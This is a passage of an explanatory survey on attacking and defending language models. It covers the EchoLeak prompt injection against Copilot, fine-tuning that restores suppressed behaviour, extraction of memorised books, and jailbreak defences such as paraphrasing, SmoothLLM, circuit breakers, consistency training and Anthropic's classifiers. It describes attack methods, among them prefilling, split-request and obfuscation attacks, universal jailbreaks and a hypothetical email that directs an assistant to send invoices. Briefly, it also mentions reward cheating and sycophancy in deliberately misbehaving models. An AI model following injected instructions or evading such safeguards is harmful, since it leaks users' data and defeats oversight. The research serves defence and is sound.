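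Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections, a filter to remove external links from answers, and a rule restricting the sites from which a reply could load content. Aim Labs found a way past all three. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs reported it privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

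In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the victim had to click a link. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate its novelty when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. Willison attributes all these attacks to systems that combine private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out.

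Removing any one of these would stop the leak, but each is useful. Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside emails from Copilot, but Copilot then misses any relevant information in them. The fix did not end the problem. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a later flaw with the same one-line description, a severity of 7.1 and no known exploitation.

### Abilities that survive refusal training

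Adversarial training is designed for cases where only the defender sets the weights, but anyone who can fine-tune a model can change them. This hardly matters for a classifier, because people gain nothing by making their own copy less accurate. With a generative model, however, fine-tuning may restore harmful abilities that refusal training suppressed but did not remove from the weights.

An attacker who alters a model's weights also has an easier job than the developer. Rando and colleagues note that the altered model need not stay generally capable, as long as it gives the harmful answer. Defences against fine-tuning are hard to test because the tester must search through possible changes to the weights, and a model often has a thousand times more weights than an input has values. Closed models are also exposed when a company lets customers fine-tune them through an online service.

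*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) illustrates how fine-tuning can bring back behaviour that a developer has suppressed. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 all refuse direct requests for long passages from copyrighted books. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an author's books and tested it on books they had left out. The models reproduced passages from the omitted books, the longest of which ran to hundreds of consecutive words. The fine-tuning data did not contain those passages, so the models must have learned them earlier. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start.

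### Memorised training data

Classifiers also reveal something about their training data. An attacker can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set, which exposes that person's diagnosis if everyone in the set has the same rare disease. The developer can reduce this leak, though not always stop it, by returning only a label without probabilities. That defence does not work for a generative model, because its output has the same form as its training data and can include the record itself.

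*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights store a text in some form, from extraction, where the model outputs it. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, because shorter matches can be coincidental.

By that kind of standard, extraction from commercial models is possible, but the amount recovered varies. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak. The settings differed, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. Most of the team's experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. *Extracting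 memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found similar variation across 200 books, although Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised a few of them in full.

Some higher figures are doubtful. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects this measure, which counts matches as short as five words and pools them from 100 answers per excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that could reveal the wording. The study would need a control, such as a book the models could not have seen, to show how much of the total came from memory.

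Repetition is a major cause of memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical models with and without chosen passages, which they inserted up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training set, and models could forget passages that appeared only early in training.

Developers therefore remove duplicates before training. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), exact methods delete repeated strings, for example of 50 tokens or more, and approximate methods look for documents that closely resemble each other. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model produced about a tenth as much memorised text without a prompt after deduplication. Near-copies also contribute to memorisation. *Merlin* (2026), summarising earlier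 research, estimates that each has about 0.8 of the effect of an exact copy. Deduplication also does not guarantee that a model won't memorise a text that appears only once.

Differential privacy does give one. It requires that, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example, and any set *O* of possible resulting models,

P[*T*(*D*) in *O*] ≤ e^ε · P[*T*(*D*′) in *O*] + δ.

*T* is the training procedure, which is randomized. A small ε means that one example can barely affect the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (Both symbols had different meanings in the discussion of images above.) To achieve this, the training program calculates a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a maximum length, and adds random noise to their sum before updating the weights.

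*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, at ε = 2. Apart from the allowance δ, including a given 1,024-token sequence in the training data makes any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Google tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. However, the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate examples, and some documents could appear up to seven times. For seven copies, the standard bound rises to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

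The loss in ability is large. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the comparable Gemma 3 model answered 39.8%. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less computation, but it leaves the pre-training data unprotected and still lowers performance. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model's accuracy at sorting news fell from 90.1% to 77.1% when it was fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 8. A stricter setting, ε = 3, lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

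Training with differential privacy can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, an automated checker found support for 37.7% of the model's claims when it was trained without differential privacy and 31.6% when it was trained with it (ε = 8). The noise added in private training spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens, which makes wrong ones more likely. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles than in the non-private model's, at a weaker privacy setting (ε = 16).

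### Outputs that become actions

An agent is a program that runs a model repeatedly, carries out the actions in its output, such as searching the web or sending a message, and feeds the results back as new input. An operator can often have a person review a classifier's doubtful cases before acting on them, but an agent may take many steps between checks, and hostile text that enters at one step can influence all the later ones. Requiring a person to approve every step would restore the safeguard but use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

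Suppose an attacker sends an accountant an email that looks like a routine query from a supplier but includes a request for any AI assistant to forward recent invoices. A spam filter scores the email and puts it in the inbox or the junk folder. The inbox may be the right choice, because the email advertises nothing and carries no malware. If it is the wrong choice, the accountant receives one unwanted email, and the attacker still has to fool the accountant. The filter's operator can later add the email to the training data with the correct label.

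Now the accountant asks an assistant that can read and send mail to summarise the morning's messages. The model receives the attacker's email in the same stream of text as the accountant's request. If it follows the attacker's paragraph, the assistant searches the mailbox and sends the invoices, and the accountant may see only a normal summary. Relabelling the email afterwards can't undo this, because the invoices have already been sent. Vassilev and colleagues describe a worse version, in which the assistant also sends similar emails to everyone in the address book, so the attack spreads like a worm.

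An attacker can send many such emails, so safeguards outside the model are more dependable. For instance, the company can require the accountant's approval before anything leaves the company. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injections will sometimes succeed and restrict what the model can then do.

### Risks that both kinds share

However, evasion, poisoning and extraction affect both predictive and generative models. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004 and poisoned one filter's training data in 2008. Attackers can reconstruct parts of either kind of model by sending it carefully chosen queries.

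Real attacks on classifiers also go beyond small, calculated changes. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. A machine may also act on a wrong label. For example, altered images have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into the opposite lane.

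Defences for generative models often include a guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that blocks harmful prompts and answers. Its labels are fixed, so developers can train it on labelled examples and count its mistakes. But its input is still free text, which attackers can change without limit. Attackers can evade a guard classifier like any other classifier, as they did with the one protecting Copilot.

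A guard adds more protection when it fails on different attacks from the model behind it. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model's own refusals and 5% get past the guard. If the failures are independent, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the guard also gets past the model, 5% get past both, the same as with the guard alone.

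## Open chat models defended against jailbreaks

A university or company that runs an open-weight chat model on its own computers has to protect it without the developer's help, because the developer cannot monitor the traffic or repair the model remotely. Most research on this situation uses models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The attacker is usually a user with only black-box access.

The operator can filter or alter the model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. This needs no training data and works with any model. The operator can also retrain the model to respond differently to hostile prompts, but this takes more work and can reduce the model's general ability.

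### Paraphrasing the prompt

In a paraphrase defence, a language model rewrites each user's message and passes only the new version to the chat model. Researchers proposed it to counter jailbreaks in which a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes a refusal unlikely. These strings usually look like gibberish, and rewriting destroys them. A jailbreak in ordinary language, such as a role-play, can survive because a faithful paraphrase keeps its meaning.

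Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open models with 250 prompts each, then tried four defences on two of them. Paraphrasing cut the share of successful prompts from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the share rose from 50% to 60%. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the rise on Mistral, from 10 successes to 12, could easily be chance and doesn't show that paraphrasing did harm.

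The improvement on Llama is also uncertain because the judge was faulty. It was a simple program that counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. The list had only straight apostrophes, so the program missed refusals written with curly ones. In the full test, it counted 102 successes out of 250 (40.8%) on Llama-3.1-8B, but at least 49 of those were refusals. With a language model as the judge, the success rate was 18.4%. The 45% baseline in the defence test came from the simple program, so it may be much too high.

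Bayoumi and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a larger test, which used 300 harmful requests and Mistral-7B as the paraphraser. Paraphrasing lowered attack success from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference, because half of Niloy and Rahaman's 20 prompts disguised the request with codes or unusual spelling, which a paraphrase is likely to disrupt.

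Paraphrasing also requires running a language model a second time, which raised the average response time on Mistral-7B from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. Paraphrasing blocked none of the ten harmless prompts that Niloy and Rahaman tried, but a sample that small is compatible with a true blocking rate as high as 26%. Counting blocked prompts also misses cases where the paraphrase changes a harmless request.

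### Voting over altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing from images to prompts. Their defence works as follows:

1. A program makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. The chat model answers every copy.
3. A judge decides whether each answer complies with a harmful request.
4. If more than half of the answers do, the program returns one of those at random. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

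Strings found by automated search are fragile, so the defence works well against them. The best-known such attack succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2, two open models from 2023. With more than six copies and random character replacement, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies reduced them to 13.9% and 3.1%.

Voting makes the protection stronger than a single altered copy would. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability *a*, the vote defeats it with probability

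Σ C(*N*, *t*) · *a*^*t* · (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and *a* = 0.8, the vote stops the attack 99.4% of the time. With *a* = 0.3, however, it does so only 15% of the time, which is worse than using one altered copy. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

To calculate *a*, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails whenever at least *k* characters of the added string change. This may not be true of a jailbreak in fluent language, since a model can still understand a request with several typing errors. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for images, which holds regardless of how the classifier works.

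When another language model wrote the attack prompts in ordinary language, SmoothLLM only halved the attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also rates character changes as only moderately effective against such prompts, and proposes changes that preserve meaning instead.

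The defence also reduced Llama 2's accuracy on harmless questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that searched for strings that would survive the smoothing, and it was no more successful than the original. But this attack still relied on finding strings, and an attacker who knows the defence can more easily write the jailbreak in plain language.

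### Checking the answer

An output check inspects the finished answer, so it can catch a jailbreak however the prompt was worded. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defence that combines such a check with spotlighting and a self-reminder. It had the lowest attack success rates in their comparison, although an attacker with ten attempts still got past it on almost half of the requests to Qwen.

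The researchers saved every answer that the check blocked, so they could measure its contribution in the one-attempt test. Without the check, the attack success rate would have been 18.3% instead of 9.7% on Qwen, and 6.0% instead of 4.0% on Llama. The check stopped almost half of the attacks that got past the other layers on Qwen and a third on Llama. Adding the self-reminder to spotlighting lowered the rate on Qwen much less, from 20.3% to 18.3%.

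The input layers and the check contributed different shares of the extra refusals of harmless prompts on the two models. Qwen refused 24 of 250 harmless prompts with no defence and 49 with the full defence. The check caused 16 of those 49 refusals, so it seems to account for 16 of the 25 extra ones, although Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that the input layers cause most of the unwanted refusals. On Llama, the check accounts for only about 4 of 44 extra refusals. An operator therefore has to measure the effects of the input layers and the check on their own model before deciding which to keep.

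The two input layers, spotlighting and the self-reminder, often fail on the same requests. Under repeated attack on Qwen, the self-reminder failed on 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting, compared with 60% of all requests. That overlap is only somewhat greater than if the two failed independently. But both layers, unlike the check, depend on the model obeying an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text.

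An earlier version of the defence applied the protection only to prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky, so that fewer harmless requests would be refused. The classifier failed to flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and accepted the extra refusals.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, also found that checking the model's answer worked best. They compared five defences on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 prompts per combination and DeepSeek-R1 as a separate judge of the answers. When the defence checked the answer, attacks succeeded on about 9.5% of prompts for Llama 3.2 1B and on none for two other models. Filtering the prompt for suspicious phrases was the weakest method, and attacks still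 succeeded on about 42% of prompts for Llama 3.2 3B. Long prompts with elaborate reasoning still got past the defences. The defended models faced harder prompts than the undefended ones, so the study cannot show how much each defence reduced attack success.

A check can only block what its judge classifies as harmful. Small models are bad at judging their own answers, which is one reason companies such as Anthropic train dedicated guard classifiers.

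### Why refusal training is shallow

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with the answers they want. Many use preference training, in which each request comes with a good answer, such as a refusal, and a bad one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the good answer more probable relative to the bad one.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word, so training can meet its objective by changing how answers begin. Suppose training lowers the probability of a compliant opening from 90% to 1% but leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. An attacker who gets the model past the opening then receives the same answer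 as before the training.

Testers can measure this by prefilling, which means writing the start of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried it on two open models with ordinary refusal training. Llama-3-8B complied with 12.4% of plain harmful requests, but with 84.9% after prefilling. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 57.8% to 95.0%.

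One remedy is to train on answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal at a random point, so that the model learns to stop partway through. Changing the order and stages of preference training may also help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged method suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged across three models. It also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

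The model may hold better information about harm than its behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a half-written answer. A linear probe, a classifier that needs very little compute, could then tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's activations at the marker. The difference became clearer as the answer got longer. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. This suggests that a defence could act on the model's internal states rather than on its opening words.

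### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are an early defence of this kind. The aim is to alter the internal states that accompany harmful text, so that the model cannot continue such text however the attacker got it to start. Training uses a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and minimises

*L* = *c*₁ · max(0, cos(*h*₀(*s*), *h*(*s*))) + *c*₂ · ‖*h*₀(*r*) − *h*(*r*)‖.

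- *s* is a harmful text and *r* is a harmless one.
- *h*₀ is the internal state of the original model on a text, written as a list of numbers, and *h* is the state of the model in training on the same text.
- cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
- The double bars measure the distance between two states.
- *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the balance between the two terms. At the start of training all the weight is on the first, and by the end they are equal.

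The first term pushes the state on harmful text away from its old direction. For example, if the original state is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the penalty is still high. At (4, −3) the cosine is 0 and the penalty disappears. Because of the max function, pushing the state further, into the opposite direction, does not lower the penalty below 0. The second term keeps the states on harmless text as they were, to preserve the model's abilities.

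A model that refuses well seldom enters the states that need changing, so Zou and colleagues removed the users' requests from many examples and kept only the harmful answers. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and innocent questions that sound dangerous. For Llama, it also included refusals, so that training would not damage the model's existing refusal behaviour.

They tested the result in ten ways, including with plain requests and prefilling. On average across these tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. With prefilling, it fell to 4.9% on Mistral and 3.3% on Llama. Scores on general ability tests dropped by less than 1%. On ordinary user conversations, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. At that rate, a public service using the Llama model would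 turn away about one extra harmless request in 25.

Developers adversarially trained a Mistral model against one automated search attack, which then succeeded on only 7.8% of requests. Two attacks that used ordinary language still succeeded on 59.9% and 68.7%. As with the early image classifiers trained on one-step attacks, the protection did not extend far beyond the attack used in training. The protection from circuit breakers depends instead on the examples of harm used in training. Models trained on one category of harmful text were less protected against others, especially when the training category was narrow.

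Zou and colleagues also trained probes that leave the model's weights unchanged and stop an answer when its activations look harmful. On Llama, the average attack success rate over five of the tests was 9.0% with a linear probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers, when both refused ordinary conversations at the same rate. The attackers did not know about the probe, so it may protect less well against attackers who do.

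*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later showed that one of the original tests was too weak to support the strongest robustness claims. That test directly altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, and it succeeded on 9.6% of requests with Llama. Schwinn improved the attack and reached 100%. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so the result does not show that a user could do the same by typing text.

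### Training for consistency

A model often refuses a plain harmful request but answers the same request when it is wrapped in a role-play or another adversarial prompt. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the wrapped version as it does to the plain one, using its own response to the plain request as the target. No one has to write new refusals, and the targets stay up to date when the developer changes the model's policy.

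Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Output consistency training, an existing method, teaches the model to write the same answer to both prompts. Activation consistency training, which they introduced, teaches it to have the same internal states, by minimising

*L* = average over *l* and *t* of ‖*h*(wrapped)[*l*, *t*] − *h*₀(plain)[*l*, *t*]‖².

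Here *h*₀ comes from the model before training, *h* comes from the model in training, *l* is a layer, and *t* is a position in the text. The average covers only the positions at the end where the two prompts have identical tokens. If the requests are worded differently, those are mainly the markers that end the user's message and open the assistant's turn. By then the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to answer.

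Circuit breakers and activation consistency training both compare a model's internal states with those of an earlier version of the model. Circuit breakers move the states on harmful text away from the earlier ones, while consistency training moves the states on a disguised request towards those on the plain request, which the model already refuses. Consistency training therefore cannot teach a model to refuse a request that it answers in plain form, and would instead make it answer the disguised version more reliably. For this reason, Irpan and colleagues used only requests that the model refused in plain form.

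In tests by Irpan and colleagues, output training stopped more jailbreaks than activation training but caused more unnecessary refusals. On Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training reduced attack success on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. The output-trained model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the activation-trained model answered 88.3%. The researchers expected that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce the refusals.

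In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) got a different ranking on five open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They trained each model on about 100 pairs of plain and wrapped harmful requests. To preserve its abilities, they added 100 harmless prompts on which its behaviour should stay the same.

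They then ran two tests on each model. The fixed test used one prepared jailbreak per request. In the adaptive test, another language model, trained by reinforcement learning to attack that target, had up to 40 attempts per request. The table gives the share of requests on which attacks succeeded, first in the fixed test and then in the adaptive one.

| Model | No added defence | Output consistency | Activation consistency |
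|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% / 94% | 0.0% / 1% | 4.5% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% / 100% | 18.4% / 30% | 0.0% / 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% / 100% | 51.0% / 36% | 2.4% / 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% / 88% | 14.3% / 57% | 11.2% / 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% / 97% | 0.0% / 15% | 1.0% / 0% |

Activation training did at least as well as output training against the adaptive attacker on every model. One likely reason is that output training has to reproduce a long chain of thought, whereas activation training acts just before the reasoning starts. To test this, Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning in favour of complying. Models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training complied. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer,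 the kind of attack that defeats shallow refusal training, and the model with activation training refused all 82 requests.

Activation training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.7 points on Gemma and 7.9 points on GPT-OSS. Output training lowered them by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Shah and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, which makes the low attack rates hard to judge.

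In another experiment, the researchers calculated the average change that activation training had made to the internal states and added it to the original Qwen3-8B as it ran, without retraining. At the highest strength, the model refused every jailbreak but also 21% of harmless prompts, and Qwen3-1.7B refused 56% of the harmless prompts. These figures do not describe the trained models, but they suggest that the same internal change can make a model refuse both jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

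Subtracting the change from the trained Qwen3-8B cut its refusals to about 1% of jailbreaks. The experiment worked less cleanly on the three other models. At least for Qwen, anyone with the weights could remove the defence without fine-tuning, so the defence protects a hosted service but not a downloaded copy.

Consistency training can also have side effects. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested seven methods on 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced some faults, such as cheating on tasks to gain a reward, but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy with prompt pairs designed for that purpose, so the effect on sycophancy probably depends on what the training holds constant.

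### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Testing GPT-OSS-20B only with prepared jailbreaks would have greatly understated its vulnerability. They succeeded on only 12.2% of requests with no added defence, whereas the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94%. Bayoumi and colleagues also found that success rates rose with repeated attempts in all eight of their tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that adaptive attacks defeat most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

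Fixed tests also lose value as models change. Bayoumi and colleagues began with two widely used benchmarks but dropped them because attacks on their undefended models succeeded on only 0.7% of the prompts in one and 2.2% in the other. This left almost no room for a defence to show any benefit. Adding recent successful attacks to a benchmark helps only partly, since many work on just one model. Of the prompts that had beaten a defended Qwen, only 7% also worked when the researchers tried them once on Llama with the same defence.

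An adaptive test can still underestimate the danger if the attacker is weak. On Qwen3-1.7B with output consistency training, Shah and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% of requests in up to 40 attempts, while the prepared jailbreaks succeeded on 51% with one attempt each, so the adaptive attacker evidently missed prompts that work. An attacker that learns from rewards may also make little progress when nearly all of its attempts fail, so some of the near-zero success rates could partly reflect poor learning. As with image classifiers, the safest figure to use is the highest success rate from any test.

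Even small operators can afford adaptive testing. Bayoumi and colleagues ran the attacker and the target together on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and ran the judge on a laptop. Each harmful request took about four minutes, and the eight full tests took about 165 hours in total.

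## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add guard classifiers that users cannot remove. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two generations of such a system in detail. The system covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which reliably get detailed answers to nearly every question in that area. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that making such a weapon takes many steps and that someone without training cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A universal jailbreak is therefore as useful to that person as a model with no safeguards, while a jailbreak that works only on an occasional question is of limited use.

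### Training data from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, for example, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless list matters because a classifier that has only seen harmful chemistry may learn to block all chemistry. Anthropic turns the rules into training data as follows:

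1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes examples that turned out to be refusals.
3. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new attacks.
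5. The developers add harmless requests written by contractors and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole collection.

When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new data.

The 2025 system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read Claude's answer, without the prompt, and updated its score after every token. If the score passed a threshold, the service cut off the answer. Users could therefore see an answer as it was generated, without waiting for a check of the full text.

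In training, the output classifier had to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer was harmful. Its loss was

*L* = λ · *L*(text) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over every position *t*.

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln *p*ₜ when *y* is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) when *y* is 0, so it grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. *L*(text) is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, included to stabilise training, and λ is its weight. The formula applies the whole answer's label even to its first few words, a problem that recurred when Anthropic trained its probes.

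### The first tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took part. It offered rewards of up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a single jailbreak that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best participant got answers to six questions, with all of that person's attempts combined. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

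Sharma and colleagues argue that the classifiers still hinder an attacker who needs every step of a long process, even if they let through answers to six questions out of ten. If each step has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. In the test, more than 30 of the submitted reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest. An attacker may also find the missing steps elsewhere.

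A second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. It guarded only against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. A version with rules for the wider range of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, so the 0.38-point increase was small partly because the classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

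Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the classifiers, focused on chemical weapons, to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attackers had the advantage of an automatic grader, which showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live service it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

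### Two weaknesses and a way to count them

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this design in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into pieces and spreads them through harmless text, so the input classifier does not block it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, which the output classifier cannot always interpret without seeing the prompt. Both attacks exploit the fact that each classifier sees only one side of the conversation.

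These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

To compare possible repairs, Cunningham and colleagues ran a series of red-teaming campaigns with cash rewards of up to $35,000. Participants had to find one strategy that worked on eight target questions about weapons. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the key points in an unguarded model's answers. An attack succeeded on a question if the guarded model's answer covered enough of these points to score at least half as high as the unguarded model's. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five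 of the eight questions.

Rubric scores can overstate success. In the 2025 campaign, some participants scored well by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points, or by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers would have been much less useful to a real attacker than their scores implied.

The main result is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. It measures how much searching people had to do to find a serious weakness, which is different from an attack success rate. Someone who finds a weakness may be able to reuse it until the developer fixes it.

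### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The first fix was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then the answer as Claude writes it. A disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the instruction to disguise it. The answer also often combines the pieces of a split request, and the result tends to look like the coded messages that the input classifier was already trained to block. Cunningham and colleagues therefore needed no new training method and kept running their existing input classifier through the answer.

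Anthropic compared the exchange classifier with a rebuilt version of its older two-classifier system. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Four of the 13 got the model to answer all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One of the two found on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours' work.

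The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers because it used the larger model to read everything, whereas the older system had used a smaller model to read the answers.

### A cheap first stage

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because it does not refuse anything itself.

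The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier had used.

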